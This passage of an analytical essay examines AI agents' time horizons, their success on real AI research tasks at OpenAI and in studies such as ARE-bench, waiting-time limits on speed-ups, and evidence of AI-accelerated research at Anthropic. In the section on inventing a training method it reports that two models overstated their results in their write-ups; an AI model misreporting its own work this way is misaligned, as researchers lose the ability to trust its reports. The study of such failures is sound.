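If horizons on both kinds of task grow at the same rate, the gap between them amounts to a delay. Let k be the ratio between the two horizons and D the doubling time. Agents then reach a given horizon on the harder kind of task later by

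lag = D × log₂ k

Three extra messiness points have about the same effect as making a task 2.9 times as long. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach the same level on the messier tasks about five and a half months later. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would reach it about 11 months later. This is good evidence against the claim that agents can improve only on tidy problems, at least for the range of tasks METR tested.

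The trend is less informative about research outside that range. METR scored even the messier half of its 2025 tasks automatically, and none had a messiness score above 8, so they included nothing like writing a good research paper. The trend also doesn't show that agents are learning to cope with delay. They could improve on tasks with slow experiments by writing better code or choosing better experiments, while still wasting much of the time they spend waiting.

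Agents show signs of progress on work without a clear score. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than practical usefulness, because METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A benchmark that needs people to judge each result produces far fewer measurements than one with automatic scoring, and disagreements between judges make each measurement noisier.

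## Whether measured horizons predict success on real research tasks

A time horizon describes benchmark tasks, but people often cite it to forecast what AI will do at work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing METR's chart commonly suggest that AI could soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Applied to AI research, the inference goes like this:

1. An agent has a 50% horizon of h hours on benchmark tasks.
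2. A research task that takes a person h hours is about as hard for the agent as a benchmark task of the same length.
3. The agent will therefore complete that research task about half the time.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that equal lengths mean equal difficulty. Suppose instead that a real task of t hours is as hard for the agent as a benchmark task m times as long. METR's curve then becomes

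p = σ(β(log h − log(mt)))

and the agent's horizon on real work is h/m. If m is 1, the inference holds. If m is 10, an agent with a 20-hour horizon on benchmarks has a two-hour horizon on real research.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes it possible to estimate m. OpenAI tracked how often coding agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers delegated to them. The table gives the success rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), next to a prediction from METR's curve.

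| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 | Predicted from a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 79% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 72% |

The prediction uses a 27-hour horizon because Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, on new tasks with checkable answers. It assumes a slope of 0.6, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply. The task length for each band is its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

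Two success rates are just enough to fit a curve. The October figures give a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes, so m is about 12. The March figures give a horizon of 51 minutes. The horizon on delegated tasks grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.8-fold. Agents also improved quickly on real work, but from a much lower level than on METR's tasks.

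The value of 12 for m is rough because OpenAI's researchers probably used a mix of models, some with horizons well below 27 hours. If the typical agent had a 12-hour horizon, m would be between 5 and 6.

### How OpenAI estimated success and length

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the method OpenAI used before updating it for the November comparison. An agentic AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

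Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make agents look better than they are, because tasks without clear outcomes often lack clear feedback. If 30% of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on only 20% of those, a reported success rate of 46% would correspond to 38% across all tasks.

Estimates of human effort are also imprecise. When Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the human hours behind a set of code changes, the models agreed closely on which changes took longer (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale) but less on the number of hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, a wider gap than one of OpenAI's bands covers. If the true times were 2.5 times OpenAI's estimates, the October horizon would be 5.5 hours and m would be about 5.

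OpenAI and METR may also measure time differently. OpenAI's bands refer to human effort, which suggests active time, while METR's task lengths probably include waiting. If waiting made up half of every METR task, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 13.5 hours of active time, and m would fall from 12 to 6. The actual correction is probably smaller, because many of METR's tasks are ordinary programming, which involves little waiting.

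### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from March to October doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Such a change could have made progress look slower or faster than it was.

Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contains routine tasks and difficult ones. In March, 72% of the tasks are routine, and agents complete 30% of the routine tasks and 5% of the difficult ones, for an overall rate of 23%. By October, agents complete 70% of the routine tasks and 30% of the difficult ones. If researchers have responded by delegating difficult tasks more often, so that only 40% of the tasks are routine, the overall rate is 46%, compared with the 59% it would have been with March's mix of tasks.

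The bias could also be in the opposite direction if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped delegating the rest. The September edition supports the first possibility, because OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

In either case, the success rates cover only work that people chose to hand over. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, according to the September edition. People still set research priorities and judged which ideas were worth pursuing. A random sample of research work would include more of those decisions, and agents would probably do worse on it, because METR found that their judgment was weaker when feedback was neither clear nor fast.

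### What counts as success without help

Much of the gap comes from counting only tasks that agents completed without intervention. In the September edition, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If half of October's successes on tasks of that length also involved an intervention, agents succeeded on 70% of the tasks in total, close to the 72% that a 27-hour benchmark horizon predicts.

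Whether these assisted successes should count depends on what the researcher did. If a researcher noticed that an agent was evaluating a model on its own training data and told it to start again, the agent would have failed without help. But if the researcher only told it which of two datasets to use, a benchmark's instructions would have included that information. A researcher may also step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished alone. The success rate to compare with METR's tasks is therefore somewhere between 35% and 70%.

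This also explains how OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, even though agents working alone completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks done under human direction. With a person answering questions and correcting mistakes, an agent can do much longer tasks than it can alone, although this takes some of the person's time.

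### Watching training runs and writing serving code

Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI estimated that from the beginning of August to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users.

On METR's curve with a slope of 1, making a task 11 times as long would lower the success rate from 79% to 25%. With a flatter slope, the same drop would take an even larger increase in length. Unless the monitoring tasks were far shorter, m must differ a lot between kinds of research work, and a single horizon for "research" would be misleading.

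Long waits alone don't make a task hard for an agent. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, which involves more waiting than almost any other research task. The agent reads a series of numbers and looks for signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the loss. It doesn't have to make the run finish sooner or work out what to try next. Tests of serving code usually return results much faster, but the code has to fit into a large existing system and work on particular hardware.

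When a task involves waiting for an experiment, its measured length depends heavily on whether the waiting counts. Suppose a person checks a two-day training run six times and spends five minutes on each check. The task takes half an hour of effort but 48 hours of wall-clock time. If wall-clock time is used, an agent that can read a loss curve would appear to have completed a very long task.

The 79% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often runs go wrong. If one run in five had a problem and a correct report counted as success, an agent that always reported no problem would succeed 80% of the time.

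### Naam's comparison of forecasts with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used company data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimated an 80% horizon inside each of two companies, using OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For comparison, Naam derived METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

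| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI reconstruction of the frontier on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, extrapolated the growth of time horizons to forecast very rapid progress. The reconstructed frontier horizon in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the matching models' benchmark horizons were a little over six hours. In that case, the ratio changes about fourfold depending on which benchmark estimate Naam uses.

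The curve fitted to OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. But the 16-minute figure is an extrapolation, because the shorter of the two task-length bands starts at two hours. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would rise by only five minutes, so it is a much safer basis for comparison.

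Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two-band fit gives a similar result for March to October, with the 80% horizon rising only from 13 minutes to 16 while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. If the extrapolation is right, agents got much better at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

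### Objections to the comparison

An addendum to Naam's post addresses three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the right measure. The conversion from ECI affects the result, especially at 80%. METR measured a 27-hour horizon directly, and if the model it tested had the same slope as Opus 4.6, that model's 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours. That is 13 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, rather than 33 times. A different conversion could therefore cut the ratio by more than half, but a large gap would remain.

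Naam argues more generally that automatic scoring pushes benchmarks toward clear-cut problems. This argument doesn't depend on ECI, and METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length supports it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence about the best agents. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which are based on the frontier as a whole. It matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those to the models used inside each company. Naam argues that Anthropic hasn't released data of comparable quality and should. METR assessed internal Anthropic data and found that the company's models were accelerating AI progress, but Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

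The objection about impossible tasks has the largest effect on the numbers. METR includes a task in its suite only if it believes that the task can be done. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a share u of delegated tasks is impossible, the success rate becomes

p = (1 − u)σ(β(log h − log t))

and can never exceed 1 − u, however short the tasks are. With u at 20% or more, no agent could have an 80% horizon on the full set of tasks.

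If 30% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible in both March and October, agents would have succeeded on the remaining tasks 66% and 50% of the time in October. That gives a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.3 hours. The 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months since March, the same pace as METR's. The 30% figure is illustrative and probably too high, but the example shows that impossible tasks could explain the slow growth Naam observed at 80%. They would not close the gap at 50%, where m would still be almost 5.

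A measure of how capable agents are should exclude impossible tasks, but an estimate used to plan a research project should include them, because researchers can't always tell beforehand which tasks are impossible. People would fail at impossible tasks too, so a fair comparison between agents and people would also need a human success rate on the same requests.

### How knowledge of a project changes a task's length

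Task length depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues define it as the time needed by someone with relevant expertise but no knowledge of the specific task. They found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. At those ratios, an issue that a maintainer fixes in half an hour would take a contractor 2.5 to 9 hours.

This difference alone could account for the gap between OpenAI's data and METR's. OpenAI may have estimated how long its tasks would take one of its own researchers, who already knows the code. If so, those estimates need to be multiplied by 5 to 18 to be comparable with METR's. The table applies both ends of that range to a 27-hour horizon, again with a slope of 0.6.

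| OpenAI's estimate | Length for an outsider | Predicted success | Observed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 14 to 51 hours | 41% to 60% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 28 to 102 hours | 31% to 49% | 35% |

Both observed rates fall within the predicted range, which is consistent with agents performing about as their benchmark horizons suggest, as long as task length means the time someone new to the project would need. However, the contractor comparison used software issues instead of research tasks, and OpenAI's estimates may not describe an insider. The range is also so wide that many other explanations would be consistent with the observed rates.

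Lack of knowledge may also affect agents differently from contractors. An agent can read an entire code repository in minutes, so documented details should slow it down less than a person. But it can't learn undocumented details this way, such as a team's decision in conversation to ignore a certain dataset.

The disadvantage should shrink if an agent can keep what it learns. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour for an issue and a contractor needs ten, nine of them spent learning how the project works. If the contractor then fixes nine similar issues in an hour each, the ten issues take the contractor 19 hours and the maintainer ten. The ratio of their times falls from 10 to 1.9. An agent that starts every session from nothing would have to relearn the whole project each time.

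### Agents that have the context but don't use it

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) tests how well agents continue research that is already under way. Its 75 tasks are built from requests that recruited researchers had made to agents in their own projects. Each task recreates the project's files as they stood at the time of the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts. The agent also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average. It passes only if it meets every item on a checklist it can't see.

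GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57%. The other five models passed 40% or fewer. Three of those five would have passed about 69% if the checklist had covered only the requested output and general standards. The actual checklist also covered earlier decisions and the project's existing materials, and those three models passed between 28% and 40%.

Adding items to a checklist lowers an all-or-nothing pass rate, whatever the items are about. If the contextual items had doubled the checklist's length and been no harder than the others, a 69% pass rate would have fallen to 48% (0.69 squared). The observed rates were even lower, so the contextual items were probably harder, unless they made up well over half of the checklist.

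In one task, an agent had to repair a training script so that an interrupted experiment could continue. Two attempts got the model training again. One met all 20 requirements, but the other met only 16, because the agent had changed how the script handled coordinates, labels and losses from what a paper in the project's files specified. The agent would have quickly seen that training had resumed, but it couldn't have learned from this that it was now running a different experiment.

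The agent failed even though it had the paper, because it didn't recognize that the paper still constrained its repair. Giving agents more documents would help only if they also got better at working out which ones matter. Designing and running experiments were among the three hardest stages of research for every model Lin and colleagues tested, so this weakness affects the central work of an experiment cycle.

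### Inventing a training method

Two other studies gave agents longer and more open-ended research problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

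These failures don't necessarily contradict the models' measured horizons. If developing the method took someone three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, then at a slope of 0.6 even an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have only a 15% chance of matching it. The study is more useful for learning why agents fall short than for testing their measured horizons.

Slow feedback probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models had enough money for many experiments. At the earlier illustrative price of $48 for a two-hour run on eight GPUs, $3,000 would pay for 62 runs. That should be enough to learn a good deal about a training method, but probably not enough to find one by trial and error alone.

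Lack of knowledge probably played some part. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better, as one would expect if the main difficulty is coming up with the idea. But they were also more capable in general, which could explain some of the improvement. They still didn't fully solve the task, so knowing about the idea wasn't enough to get its full benefit.

Poor judgment is the explanation that best fits the results. The models had to decide which ideas to test and whether a result was real, and their exaggerated write-ups suggest that they were bad at judging results. If they believed a weak method had worked, they would stop looking for a better one.

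GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's problem, but Fable 5 got much further on the optimizer speedrun, where results came back within minutes. Two models and a few runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the reversal is a reason not to use scores from a problem with fast, exact feedback to predict which agent will be better at inventing a method.

### Research that the original authors rejected

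In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who did the original work then assessed the two results and rejected both.

The study's two questions provide little evidence about how often agents succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of satisfying the authors on each question would fail both 25% of the time. Two rejections are strong evidence only against success rates above about 78%, because an agent with a higher rate would fail both questions less than 5% of the time.

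The study is more informative about where agents fail. The agents finished the engineering despite slow jobs, so waiting for results can't have been the main obstacle. Waiting could still have contributed to their failures if it led them to run fewer experiments than they needed.

Poor judgment and missing context are harder to tell apart. The authors had spent a long time on their questions and knew which findings would be new or convincing. An agent starting from a written question would have lacked some of that knowledge. A follow-up study could give one group of agents the authors' notes and early results, and another group only the question. If the authors accepted more of the first group's work, missing context would be part of the problem. If they rejected both groups' work equally often, poor judgment would be the more likely cause, although the agents might have ignored the notes,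 as some agents in ARE-bench ignored the files available to them.

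## How much elapsed time agents save when jobs set the pace

An agent that works faster shortens the active part of a task but not the time its jobs take to run, so the time it saves depends on how much of the task is spent waiting.

### The speed-up formula

Let w be the share of a task's wall-clock time that a person would spend waiting, and k the number of times faster an agent does the active work. If the person takes a total time T, then wT is waiting time and (1 − w)T is active time. An agent that runs the same jobs in the same order still waits for wT, but it finishes the active work in (1 − w)T/k. The speed-up S is the person's time divided by the agent's:

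S = T / (wT + (1 − w)T/k) = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it. As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, so S approaches 1/w but never exceeds it.

| Waiting share | Active work 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
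| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The filtering experiment described at the start took six and a half hours, including four and a half hours of waiting, so its waiting share is 69%. An agent that didn't change the jobs could complete it at most 1.44 times as fast as the researcher.

Faster work also raises the share of elapsed time spent waiting, from w to wS. If a person spends 30% of a project's elapsed time waiting, an agent that works ten times as fast spends 81% of it waiting. Further gains in the agent's speed then save little time.

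### When the agent might fail

The formula gives the time saved when the agent succeeds. If it fails, someone may have to do the task again, including the jobs. Take the worst case, in which a person discovers the failure only at the end and starts from scratch. With a success probability of p, the average time, as a fraction of what the person alone would have taken, is

w + (1 − w)/k + (1 − p)

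Trying the agent first saves time on average only if this is below 1, so p must be greater than 1/S. For an agent that works ten times as fast, p must exceed 19% when the waiting share is 10%, and 64% when it is 60%.

On a task at its 50% horizon, such an agent would therefore save 31% of the time if the task involves little waiting, but add 14% if it is mostly waiting. With a 27-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the agent's success rate falls below 64% on tasks longer than about ten hours. A failure adds less time if the person notices it early or can reuse some of the agent's results.

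### Nights and weekends

Agents also work at night, which the formula leaves out. If a researcher does eight hours of active work each day, launches a job in the evening and reads the result the next morning, they complete one cycle a day whether the job takes two hours or 14.

An agent that works ten times as fast needs 48 minutes of active time per cycle. With two-hour jobs, it completes 8.6 cycles a day, although the formula gives a speed-up of 3.6. With 14-hour jobs, it completes 1.6 cycles a day, close to the formula's 1.5. Working around the clock therefore helps the agent most when jobs are short, because the researcher's long jobs already run overnight.

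### How long experiments take and how much of a project is waiting

Very little data has been published on the share of time spent waiting for jobs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found large gaps in the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and that outside organizations build time-tracking software. Those records would need a separate entry for waiting, since a researcher may answer email or work on another project while a job runs.

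Published job durations come mostly from benchmarks and range from under two minutes in the main NanoGPT speedrun to more than four hours for some PaperBench scripts. They are weak evidence of how long jobs take in typical research, because benchmark designers usually have to choose jobs short enough to run many times.

The main speedrun is a rare case with figures for both active time and job length. METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes 16 hours of work. If people also run 100 two-minute jobs per improvement and wait for each one, waiting adds three hours and 20 minutes, or 17% of the total time. The 100 jobs are an assumption, but even with 300, waiting would make up less than 40% of the total.

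We have a figure for coding time in research inside a leading company, but none for the jobs that follow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. The shares below are based on the midpoint, a day and a half, counted as 12 working hours.

| Job length | Waiting share with 12 hours of coding | Waiting share if coding is 10 times as fast |
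|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 14% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 91% |
| 48 hours | 80% | 98% |

OpenAI has broken down its agents' output tokens by stage of research, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Token counts are a poor guide to elapsed time, because an agent can write thousands of tokens of code in a few minutes and almost none during a day-long training run.

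Depending on the kind of machine-learning research, waiting could therefore plausibly take anywhere from 10% to 80% of the time. An agent that works ten times as fast would speed up the whole task by a factor of 5.3 if the waiting share is 10%, and by a factor of 1.2 if it is 80%.

### Ways to wait less

The limit of 1/w applies only if the jobs stay the same. The next table shows how changing them affects a project with 20 experiments, each of which needs four hours of a person's active time and a six-hour job on one machine. The agent again works ten times as fast as the person. In the last row, bugs had wasted five of the original 20 runs.

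| Plan | Person's hours | Agent's hours | Agent's speed-up on the same plan | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment at a time | 200 | 128 | 1.6 | 120 |
| Five batches of four | 110 | 38 | 2.9 | 120 |
| Each job spread over four machines at 70% efficiency | 123 | 51 | 2.4 | 171 |
| Quarter-length runs, then two full runs | 130 | 51 | 2.6 | 42 |
| 12 better-chosen experiments | 120 | 77 | 1.6 | 72 |
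| No runs wasted by bugs | 150 | 96 | 1.6 | 90 |

People can use all of these methods too, so only part of the saving comes from the agent. Shortening or overlapping the jobs lowers the share of time spent waiting, so the agent's speed matters more. Running fewer experiments cuts the agent's time and the person's time by the same proportion.

Each method has a drawback. Running jobs in batches needs four times as many machines at once and leaves fewer chances to change plans. If the project therefore needed 32 experiments instead of 20, the agent would take 61 hours and use 192 machine-hours. Spreading a job over more machines keeps the experiments in order but wastes computing time because the machines have to exchange data.

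Shorter runs save time and computing but are less reliable, because an improvement in a small run may shrink, disappear or reverse in a large one. The two full-length runs in the table are a check against this, but they don't help when a good idea ranks last in the short runs.

Choosing better experiments saves elapsed time and compute together, and it can take the total speed-up past 1/w. If an agent needs only one experiment for every g that a person would run, the speed-up becomes

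S = g / (w + (1 − w)/k)

A g of 2 would double the speed-up at any waiting share. But g could plausibly be below 1, because agents have weak judgment on open-ended research. An agent with g = 0.5 would need 40 experiments for the project in the table and take 256 hours, which is longer than the person would take.

Preventing wasted runs may be easier for current agents. OpenAI staff say agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents are also already good at monitoring, which can save part of a run that has gone wrong.

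If five of the 20 runs contain a bug and an agent stops four of them after one hour, the project saves 20 hours. But the agent may also raise false alarms. If it stopped four healthy runs halfway through and had to restart them from the beginning, the project would lose 12 of those hours.

### From waiting to a shortage of machines

A researcher can also work on another project while a job runs, which produces more results per week but doesn't finish either project sooner. If each six-hour job requires four hours of work, a person who never waits can keep one and a half machines busy. An agent that works ten times as fast can keep 15 busy. If the company has only five machines, the agent's projects will spend most of their time in a queue.

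O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, makes this argument about whole companies. O'Shei thinks faster programming doesn't remove the delay of running experiments and puts more pressure on hardware and on checking results.

Much more agent labour is available to keep machines busy, according to OpenAI's September figures. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human time. OpenAI also reported that a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

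The 3.1 days are the combined time of agents that run simultaneously. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that they amount to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and don't show that research became 3.1 times as productive. If the total includes time agents spend only waiting for jobs, long jobs would raise it.

Agent use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000, more than ten times as much (Fortune, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

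The number of experiments bears more directly on elapsed time. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The rise was correlated with use of its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Agents may also have led researchers to run smaller or less promising experiments, which would raise the count without a matching rise in progress.

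An episode in the same month suggests that OpenAI had more experiments to run than its machines could handle. On August 7 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the machines. This isn't proof that compute was scarce, because people will also find lower-value uses for hardware that would otherwise sit idle.

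### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up a whole company's research. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

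This measures elapsed time, unlike a time horizon. It compares how much models improved in two periods, so the result already reflects any time researchers lost waiting for jobs.

The published estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress.

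METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, such as what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

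If the staff's figure were right and nothing else had changed, the speed-up formula would give a rough waiting share for the company. With k = 12, a doubling of speed implies a w of 45%, and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies 75% to 27%. The estimate is very indirect because the pace of capability gains isn't the same as the speed of an experiment cycle, but it shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

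METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) specifies that the finding covered limits on computing power and data. If waiting for experiments were about to stop further gains, METR would presumably have seen signs of it.

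Outsiders can't check this conclusion because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds METR's conclusions unsurprising but particularly regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis.

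The public part of the estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on messier abilities may have sped up less.

### How far faster labour can replace compute

Both sides of the dispute over compute accept that experiments need computing. They disagree about how much a company can still gain from faster researchers when its computing stays the same. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output is

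R = [(1 − w)L^ρ + wC^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight w measures how much compute matters at the start. If σ is one half, ρ is −1, and with C fixed at 1 and L equal to k the formula becomes

R = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

This is the speed-up formula again, so treating every job as fixed is equivalent to assuming an elasticity of one half. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^(1−w) × C^w, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. It has no upper limit, because in this case faster researchers can always get more from the same machines, for example with smaller runs or better experiments.

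Ryan Greenblatt's model is of this second kind, with research progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table keeps the 0.45 weight on compute and changes only the elasticity.

| Labour speed-up | Research speed-up with σ = 0.5 | With σ = 0.8 | With σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 24 | No limit |

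The columns hardly differ at a labour speed-up of 2, but at 100 the last is almost six times the first. Early gains from faster labour are therefore weak evidence of whether compute will limit later ones. Research speed doubles with a labour speed-up of 3.5 if σ = 1, or 10 if σ = 0.5, so someone who observes a doubling can't tell which σ applies without also measuring the labour speed-up well.

Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity in a July note for METR, tried to measure the increase in labour. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. In Greenblatt's model, this gives a 1.77-fold speed-up in research and development as a whole. Kwa preferred a labour estimate of about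 2.5, which could be lower if AI-written code is wordier or less useful.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a much larger figure for labour. Capability gains come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace without faster growth in training compute would require algorithmic progress to become two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, though a poll and a simple model are both weak evidence.

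In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling from faster labour already rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. In the speed-up formula, a doubling is impossible if w is above 50%. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, which was always the more plausible claim. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and no amount of labour could discover their benefits without larger training runs.

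The argument is weaker at the low end of METR's range, where a 1.3-fold speed-up rules out only waiting shares above 77%. The argument also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before, which Tadepalli (2026) doubts in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for growth in experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

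In Greenblatt's model, compute at 2.16 times its earlier trend would multiply progress by √2, accounting for half of a doubling. Labour would then need to speed up by only 1.9 times, compared with 3.5 times if compute had stayed on trend. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer without data on Anthropic's experiment compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the acceleration, but it couldn't have produced the same acceleration on the old hardware.

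Overall, the evidence is against a tight limit at current speeds, if METR's central estimate is roughly right. It doesn't show that research could become ten times as fast on a fixed supply of machines. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view from the earlier literature. They expect at least some speed-up, though compute bottlenecks could reduce it.

Compute is unlikely to stay fixed, though. Kwa estimates that it roughly triples each year, and in Greenblatt's model a tripling raises research input by a factor of 1.6 even if labour doesn't change. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour became 3.5 times as fast, research input would be 5.1 times as high. Some of that increase would offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

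### Turning horizons into research speed

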